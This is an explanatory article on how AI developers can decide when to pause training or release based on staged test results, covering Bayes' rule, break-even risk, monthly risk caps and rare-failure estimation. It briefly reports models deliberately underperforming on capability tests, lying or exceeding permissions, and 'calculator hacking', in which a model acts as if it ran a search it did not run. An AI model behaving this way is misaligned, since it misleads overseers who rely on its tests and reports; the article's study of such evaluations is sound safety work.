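# Decision rules for pausing AI development based on staged evaluation results

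## The decision, the tests and the running example

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for danger during training, before their own staff use them, before customers get access, and after release. Each of these is a stage at which the company has to decide whether to take the next step or pause. A pause halts a named activity, such as a training run, until the company has met a stated condition. A decision rule for pausing specifies in advance which test results lead to which choice, so that the company settles the standard of evidence before it sees the results.

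Anyone who writes such a rule has to answer three questions. The first is whether only bad results may change the decision, or reassuring ones too. The second is how much waiting is worth, given that more evidence might prevent a disaster but delay costs money and may help a less careful rival. The third is what to conclude when a test for a danger detects nothing.

### What a developer can pause, and what the tests measure

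Four activities matter most. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. Internal use begins when the company's staff start using the model, often allowing it to write and run code. Release gives people outside the company access to the model.

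A company can stop one of these activities and continue the others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it trained at a smaller scale. Weeks earlier, it had cut off staff access to a single model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January.

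Which activity to stop depends on the source of the danger. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one. If a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and use them to help build a weapon, withholding the model from release would not prevent the theft. The company would have to stop training until its security improved.

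The tests, or evaluations, come in three kinds. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Propensity evaluations measure how it tends to behave when nobody has asked for harm, for example whether it lies or goes beyond its permissions. Safeguard evaluations measure whether the protections around the model hold when skilled people try to get past them (red-teaming).

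A model can show dangerous capabilities in one test and still pass a test of its safeguards. Anthropic assumed in 2023 that someone who stole a model could remove its safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so it set its capability thresholds without relying on that training. Its red-teaming before release, by contrast, was meant to test whether the model could do harm with safety training and misuse detection in place. When a capability result is worrying, whether release is dangerous therefore depends on the safeguards.

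How reassuring a pass is also depends on where the threshold is set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes two numerical criteria from xAI. For release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark also had to be below 1 in 2, so a model that was dishonest in four cases out of ten would have met that criterion.

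METR covered twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine gave conditions for halting release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Microsoft, for example, planned to run a quick capability check during pretraining, at the end of pretraining and before release, with a deeper assessment of any model that showed frontier capabilities. It also planned to repeat the quick check at least every six months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

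Some tests work only at certain stages. A half-trained model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so Anthropic committed to fine-tuning models in mid-training before evaluating them. Safeguard tests have to wait until there are safeguards to attack. Some misbehaviour may show up only in use. OpenAI cut off staff access to its long-running model just after seeing failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

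### How a result changes the estimate

A test result matters to the decision to the extent that it changes the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. The estimate before the test is called the prior, and the estimate after it is called the posterior. An adverse result raises the probability and a favourable result lowers it. A clean result, in which evaluators found no sign of the danger they were testing for, is one kind of favourable result, though it sometimes lowers the probability very little.

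A prior can come from experience with earlier models, forecasts or expert judgement. Anthropic described something close to a prior in 2023, when it said that before each training run it would internally forecast the model's capabilities, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level of risk.

The test's detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm if the model is dangerous. Its false-alarm probability is the chance that it raises an alarm if the model is safe. People easily confuse the detection probability with the chance that the model is dangerous given an alarm, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. The two can differ greatly, and Bayes' rule relates them.

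The idea behind the rule is to list every way in which the observed result could have come about, and then to ask what share of that total involves a dangerous model. Write p for the prior, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm probability. A dangerous model that sets off the alarm has probability p × d, and a safe model that sets it off has probability (1 − p) × f. So:

Posterior after an alarm = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

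A dangerous model gets through clean with probability p × (1 − d), and a safe one with probability (1 − p) × (1 − f). So:

Posterior after a clean result = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

In the running example, a developer must decide whether to take the next step with a new model. The model is dangerous if taking that step with the current safeguards would lead to severe harm, and safe otherwise. The developer's prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%. The developer has a test with a detection probability of 80% and a false-alarm probability of 10%. These round numbers are illustrative, and real detection probabilities are much harder to obtain.

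With a 10% prior, 100 out of 1,000 models in the same position would be dangerous and 900 would be safe. The test would raise an alarm on 80 of the dangerous models (80%) and miss the other 20. It would also raise an alarm on 90 of the safe models (10%) and pass the other 810.

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
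| All models | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

If the developer's model doesn't set off the alarm, it is one of the 830 in the middle column, of which 20 (2.4%) are dangerous. If it does, it is one of 170, of which 80 (47%) are dangerous.

The 47% surprises most people at first, because the test catches four dangerous models in five, yet a model that sets it off is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. Since the prior is only 10%, safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, and a small fraction of the safe ones produces more alarms than a large fraction of the dangerous ones. The alarm still matters, since it raises the risk from 10% to nearly 50%, and a 47% chance of severe harm would stop most people. A clean result cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was, but 20 of the 830 models that pass would still do severe harm.

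Repeated calculations are easier with odds. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each test result multiplies the odds of danger by a number called the likelihood ratio. For an alarm, the ratio is d / f, which is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The odds become 8 to 9, and the probability of danger is 8 / 17, again 47%. For a clean result, the ratio is (1 − d) / (1 − f), which is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability is again 2.4%. The likelihood ratio depends only on the test, so two people with different priors can agree on it.

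### From a six-month pause to staged tests

The first prominent call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not base its call on test results, and it named no test that would end the pause or start another. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had more than 30,000 signatories and had failed to secure a halt.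 Max Tegmark, one of its organisers, said that executives were in a "race to the bottom", though he had not expected the letter to stop them.

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, tied pauses to evaluations. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. It meant to set a warning threshold about a factor of six in effective compute below the capability level it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test could then gain a further fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the dangerous level, with some room for training to continue during the evaluation. If a model reached the threshold and the required security was not ready, training would stop while Anthropic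 checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would build a better test and revise the policy before resuming. If the model was in fact close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its protections in place.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which called for halting development at a "Critical" level of risk. That commitment went unused until 2026, when, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company paused parts of its development over safety for the first time.

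One argument for staged tests was that they could win support from people who disagreed about AI risk. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, when METR was still named ARC Evals, argued that such policies should suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stops development if dangerous capabilities appear and lets it continue if they don't. Unlike a pause with a fixed date, such a rule would also require a company to work out beforehand which dangers it could not yet handle and what protection each one called for.

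METR itself raised several of the early objections. Voluntary commitments would not contain the risk without regulation. Cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones pressed on, so METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue in some circumstances, provided it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. The science of evaluation was also so new that nobody could promise tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. A month after publication, METR reworded a passage because readers feared that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one "globally and reliably". The same worry about cheating and partial compliance had led others to look beyond the single company. *Coordinated Pausing* examined how developers might all stop if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently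 dangerous capabilities.

The two approaches also have different defaults. The letter said powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident" that the risks would be manageable, so development would have to wait for evidence of safety. The early scaling policies mostly let training continue until a warning sign appeared.

METR's argument about broad appeal depends on the evaluations being "sufficiently accurate", and the arithmetic shows how much this condition matters. If a sceptic starts with a 1% probability that the model is dangerous and a worried colleague starts with 50%, a clean result on the example's test lowers those probabilities to 0.2% and 18%, while an alarm raises them to 7% and 89%. The colleague's 18% after a clean result is still well above the 10% that the developer in the example started from. The two may therefore disagree about whether to go on, even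 though they agree about how accurate the test is. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the colleague's probability to about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the break-even risk, the probability of danger at which going on and pausing have the same expected value.

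## Setting the level of risk at which to stop

### The break-even risk

A developer that has estimated the probability of danger still has to decide whether it is low enough. That depends on how much there is to gain and how much to lose. Suppose that taking the next step gains B if the model is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, and that pausing is worth zero. If p is the probability of danger, then:

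Expected value of going on = (1 − p) × B − p × L

Going on beats pausing when this is above zero. Moving the terms in p to one side gives B > p × (B + L), so the developer should go on only when:

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It depends only on the ratio of L to B, so setting it requires judging how many times larger the loss would be than the gain, but not putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

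In the running example, suppose the gain B is 1 and the loss L is 20. The break-even risk is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The developer's prior of 10% is above this, so continuing without a test would have an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. A clean result lowers the risk to 2.4%, which makes continuing worth about +0.5. An alarm raises the risk to 47%, and continuing would then be worth about −8.9.

The table repeats the comparison for other losses, keeping B at 1.

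| L | Break-even risk | Before the test (10%) | After a clean result (2.4%) | After an alarm (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| 20 | 4.8% | Pause | Go on | Pause |
| 100 | 1.0% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Pause | Pause | Pause |

The result changes the decision only when L is 20. If the loss is no bigger than the gain, the developer continues even after an alarm. If the loss is 100 times the gain, a clean result on this test isn't enough to justify continuing, and the developer needs a better test or better safeguards. The break-even risk is worth working out before paying for an evaluation, because it may show that no result would change the decision.

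### What pausing costs

Pausing is rarely worth exactly zero. If it costs c, going on has to beat −c, and the break-even risk becomes:

(B + c) / (B + L)

In the example, a cost of 1 doubles the break-even risk to 9.5%. At a cost of 1.1, the break-even risk reaches 10%, which is the developer's prior, so the developer could go on without testing.

The value of c includes benefits that people lose during the pause. For instance, staff lose a tool they were already using when their company cuts off access to a model. The benefits of the next step don't belong in c because they are already included in B. A developer that counts them twice will set its limit too high.

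A developer that pauses may also lose some of its lead over competitors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted development. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a halt in America would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than a month for each month of pause.

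Then there is the danger from rivals. If a rival would run the same risk whether or not the developer paused, that risk cancels out of the comparison. What counts is how much the pause adds to it. Suppose that a pause raises the chance of a rival causing the same disaster by 5 percentage points. Then c is 0.05 × L, and the break-even risk changes as follows:

| L | Pausing costs nothing | Pausing adds 5 points to a rival's risk |
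|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

If there were no rival, the break-even risk would fall towards zero as the disaster got worse, but with the rival it never falls below 5%, because pausing now risks the disaster too. Two people can therefore agree that the disaster would be terrible and on how likely the developer's own model is to cause it, but still disagree about pausing because they disagree about the 5% risk from pausing. That risk is very hard to measure and easy to exaggerate, since every company in a race can cite the others as its reason for going on.

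Finally, c can be negative, because a developer that pauses can usually take the same step later with better safeguards or more evidence, and that option has some value. If the option is worth 0.5 in the example, the break-even risk drops to 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the decision is almost exactly balanced even after a clean result.

### Whose gains and losses count

A company and the public can reach different limits from the same facts, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would make a company lose five times what it stands to gain, the company's break-even risk is 17%. If the same disaster would make the public lose 1,000 times what it stands to gain, the public's break-even risk is 0.1%. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will accept risks that the public would refuse, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

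Counting everyone alive doesn't necessarily give a low limit, though. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at once with never launching it. He concluded that launching would lower the life expectancy of people now alive only if the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97%.

The calculation is short. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gave the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumed that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

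(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom calculates that developing superintelligence would increase people's expected years of life if the risk of it killing them is below 97.1%. The break-even formula gives such a high cut-off because he counts death as the loss of the 40 years people would otherwise have had, which is small next to the 1,360 years they might gain. When he assumed that superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off fell to 33%.

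Bostrom counted only the interests of existing people and left future generations for later work. Including them greatly lowers the cut-off. Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity would keep its present numbers for another million years. Extinction would then mean losing about a million years of life per person now alive, and the cut-off would be 1,360 / 1,001,360, or 0.14%. If superintelligence also made those future lives twice as good, the gain would be about as large as the loss and the cut-off would rise to about 50%. But future people could get most of that benefit from a later and safer launch, so over a million years they would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few decades. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that, counting future people, even very long delays could be worth it if they reduced the risk of extinction.

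In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, commenters repeatedly raised this omission. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that besides their own years of life, existing people care about their children being happy and the world not ending. Another participant defended Bostrom's focus, arguing that people's saving habits, family sizes and politics show little concern for distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the stance all things considered, and that it was one element of a more complicated view.

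Other commenters disputed the size of the gain and the loss. A failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The benefits might reach only the rich. Medical research might extend lives considerably without superintelligence, in which case people would have more to lose. The table gives illustrative numbers for these objections; the 97% and 33% are Bostrom's figures.

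| Assumption | Gain per person (years) | Loss per person (years) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years of life | 1,360 | 40 | 97% |
| Success gives 60 years of life | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Ordinary medicine would give 700 years anyway | 700 | 700 | 50% |
| Failure means 1,400 years as bad as normal life is good | 1,360 | 1,440 | 49% |
| Extinction also costs a million years of future lives | 1,360 | 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
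| Only 3,000 billionaires live longer | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.0013% |

In the billionaires' case, which one commenter proposed, the average person gains about four and a half hours.

One commenter accepted the numbers but raised a different objection. Killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would produce the same average lifespan as a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet hardly anyone would accept it. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, because the certain killing would at least leave survivors to continue the species. Bostrom answered that his simple model ignored how years were distributed among people, and that deliberately killing people might differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. He also said the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable.

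The objection shows that the break-even formula is only as reliable as the values put into it. Years of life are a poor measure of value, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. If 1,400 years are worth only five times as much as 40, the cut-off is 80%.

Bostrom's 97% also applies to a different choice from the one a developer faces between stages. The developer can usually take the step later, so a pause postpones the benefits instead of forfeiting them. In Bostrom's later models, which let the launch date vary, some delay is often best. One commenter recalculated the simplest of these models, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. Every optimal launch date then moved back by at least four years. With an initial risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight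 months to 11 years.

### Limits that companies and researchers have published

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. It found that in those industries government agencies, rather than developers, commonly define the acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its potential harm. Developers then have to show that their products are safe enough. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 AI experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set AI thresholds alone.

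Companies currently set their own risk limits, and few state one that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risk relative to competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. A company that states no limit still has one in effect, since its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains, but outsiders can't easily see when that limit rises.

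The AI Futures Project has proposed an explicit limit, giving the example of a government rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

The group based the 1% cap on an estimate of how low America could push the risk on its own, not on a comparison of gains with losses. It considered the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which it supposed would last 18 months at full speed. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75% without regulation, and guessed that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. Spread over three companies,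 that came to roughly 1% per company per month. The group would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules.

A monthly limit looks much stricter than it is, because the months add up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the danger as a hazard rate, meaning the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards can be added across months, and a total hazard H corresponds to a probability of:

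1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can't happen again in later months. If three companies each run at the cap and their risks are independent, their hazards also add up.

| Time spent at the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
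| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 16% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 59% |

The 18-month figure of 42% matches the group's target of about 40%. But the policy is meant to slow development, and if the period stretched to 30 months, three companies at the cap would run a 59% risk. To hold the total at 40% over that period, the cap would have to be slightly under 0.6%.

Even the 18-month version is very permissive by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that America's aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group defends its limit by saying that even this might be extremely difficult to meet when AI is changing so fast. That may be true, but the break-even calculation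 could still show that companies shouldn't go on, however difficult the limit is to meet. With L at 1,000 and no rival, a month at the limit would carry ten times the break-even risk if B covered only that month's gain.

A company could also meet a monthly cap without reducing risk. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up over time, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step. A three-month training run with a total hazard of 6% averages 2% a month and breaks the cap. Spreading the same run over six months would meet the cap, but the run would be just as dangerous and the existing model would be in use for three more months. The extra time reduces the total risk only if safety researchers use it well.

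How well they could use it is unknown. Gan shows that a strict cap may conflict with a limit on delay. In his scenario, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most advanced model's hazard without new safety research is about 57 times the cap. Meeting the cap would take at least 17 of the 30 months the schedule allows, even if the company put all its computing power into safety research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy could meet both limits, and the regulator would have to decide which one to give up.

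### When nobody can estimate the probability

Each of these limits has to be compared with an estimate of the risk, which for new AI models may be little more than a guess. A rough guess is sometimes enough. If experts put the danger anywhere between 10% and 60%, and the break-even risk is 4.8%, the developer should pause whichever expert is right. A more precise estimate could change the decision only when the range includes the break-even risk.

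Suppose three equally credible assessors put the risk at 0.5%, 2% and 20%. If their average, 7.5%, is above the developer's threshold, the developer should pause, even if the two lower estimates are below it. An expected-value calculation should use the average because the one-in-three chance that the highest estimate is right adds a lot to the expected loss. The median, 2%, would be the same however high that estimate was.

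Averaging can't correct a bias that all the assessors share. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find AI safe, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. If there is reason to think the estimates are too low, the developer should stop well below the break-even risk. In the example, if the true risk could easily be three times the estimate, the limit should be about 1.6%.

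Most companies have avoided the problem by setting limits on a model's capabilities, which evaluators can at least try to measure. If a model reaches a limit, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Stelling and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to apply a risk limit if the company explains why the safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that limit and leaves a margin for unexpected capabilities.

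The main argument for such stand-ins is that outsiders can check them without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk, but for this reason recommends starting with simpler rules. One would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research. Another would bar them from using any model less than nine months old to help with AI research. Cheating on rules like these would be easier to spot than bias in a risk assessment.

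But the group calls capability limits "imperfect proxies" for risk, and the gap between capability and risk can be large. A capability limit does not reflect a model's behaviour or safeguards, so it gives a company no reason to choose a safer but more expensive design. It may also tempt a company to make its model underperform on the tests.

A capability threshold also doesn't free anyone from estimating risk. Suppose that a model above the threshold has a 20% chance of causing severe harm with the current safeguards, and a model below it has a 1% chance. With a break-even risk of 4.8%, a developer that knows where its model stands should go on below the threshold and pause above it. If it is unsure, and q is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the total risk is:

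q × 20% + (1 − q) × 1%

This passes 4.8% when q reaches about 20%. The developer should therefore pause while the model is still much more likely to be below the threshold than above it. Waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold would in effect mean accepting a risk of up to 20%. If better safeguards cut that risk from 20% to 4%, the developer could continue even with a model that was certainly above the threshold.

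## Working out how far a clean result lowers the risk

### The detection probability a clean result needs

In the running example, a clean result brought the risk below the break-even level of 4.8%, but only because the test caught 80% of dangerous models. Suppose it caught only 30%. Out of 1,000 models with the same initial risk, it would pass 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones. The risk after a clean result would then be 70/880, or about 8%, and the developer would have to pause despite the same clean result.

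To find the lowest detection probability that would do, work backwards from the break-even risk. A risk of 1 in 21 means one dangerous model for every 20 safe ones. Since 810 safe models pass, no more than about 40 dangerous ones can pass with them, so the test must catch about 60 of the 100. In general, when pausing costs nothing, the detection probability has to satisfy:

d > 1 − (1 − f) × [(1 − p) / p] × (B / L)

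If pausing causes a loss of c, the ratio B / L becomes (B + c) / (L − c). The table gives the required detection probability for B = 1, c = 0 and a false-alarm probability of 10%.

| Prior | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed | 11% | 91% |
| 10% | 60% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The false-alarm probability matters much less. With no false alarms at all, the 60% in the table would fall only to 55%.

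Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same requirement as a limit on the likelihood ratio. A clean result must multiply the odds of danger by at most 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds), which in the example is 1 / (20 × 1/9), or 0.45.

### No failures in n trials

Many evaluations consist of a long list of prompts, and a dangerous model may fail on only a few of them. If it fails on a fraction r of prompts, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without failing is (1 − r)^n. The detection probability is therefore:

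d = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The table shows the risk that remains after a clean run, starting from the 10% prior and assuming that safe models never fail. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur treats 100,000 as the most that is feasible.

| How often a dangerous model fails | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
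|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 1.3% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 8.3% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.9% |

A clean run on an existing test set is strong evidence against common failures. If a failure occurs only once in 10,000 prompts, 520 clean answers barely lower the risk. The evidence is also weaker if an acceptable model sometimes fails too. If a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts, getting the risk below 4.8% takes about 800 clean answers when an acceptable model never fails, and about 1,600 when it fails once in 2,000.

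Usually nobody knows how often a dangerous model would fail. The rule of three, a shortcut long used in medicine, gives a limit without that knowledge. It asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the value of r at which:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. No failures in 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Over ten million uses, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

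The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. A side effect that no patient in a trial of 1,000 suffered may be far rarer than 3 in 1,000, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The limit means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and when no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

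Two standard priors, both meant to assume little, give different estimates of the failure rate after n clean trials. One treats every failure rate as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2). The other, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and gives 0.5/(n + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the first estimate implies about 10,000 failures in ten million uses and the second about 5,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls this sensitivity to the prior dangerous. It recommends that assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the vehicle.

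The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Likewise, a hundred attacks by an expert who adapts each one to the last count as a single trial.

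The trials also have to resemble the intended use. A thousand clean answers to chemistry questions give no upper bound on how often the model will delete someone's files.

### From thousands of tests to millions of uses

No developer can run 30 million trials for every danger, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, which can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless.

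They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Each tenfold increase shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. A developer can measure this trend in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts, as in this table of made-up figures, where the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Negative logarithm |
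|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 4.1 |

With one answer per prompt, the 1,000-prompt test would very probably produce no harmful answers. Under the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would still include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

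Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger that a small test would miss, but an error of a factor of ten can easily put a risk on the wrong side of the break-even level. The forecasts also rely on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

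The method depends on measuring very small probabilities, which takes a lot of compute if it means asking the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single try, and 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

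They then used a method called importance sampling, which in their tests needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. The altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give it, so each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 samples, the altered model would give about 50 harmful answers, which count as 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the real model's probability. With 500 samples from the real model, they would probably have seen no harmful answers.

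Angell and colleagues also found that an estimate for one prompt is of little use for predicting the chance for another. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of answering a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 28% when they asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

Another approach, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten is somewhat bad, one in ten of those is worse, and one in ten of those is severe, then one answer in 1,000 is severe. Evaluators can measure each step with far fewer samples than they would need to find severe answers directly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting on twelve models with as few as 200 evaluations each. But they measured overlong and repetitive answers,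 not dangerous ones, and used artificial prompts, so they caution that their figures don't estimate how often these failures happen in real use.

All these methods can also produce falsely clean results. If the altered model seldom produces one type of failure that the real model does produce, importance sampling will usually miss it and underestimate the risk, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest events, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero. They suggest that when a missed catastrophe would be far worse than a false alarm, evaluators may do better with a method that tends to overestimate.

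Forecasts are easier to check when the failures are common enough to count after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The gap arose mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

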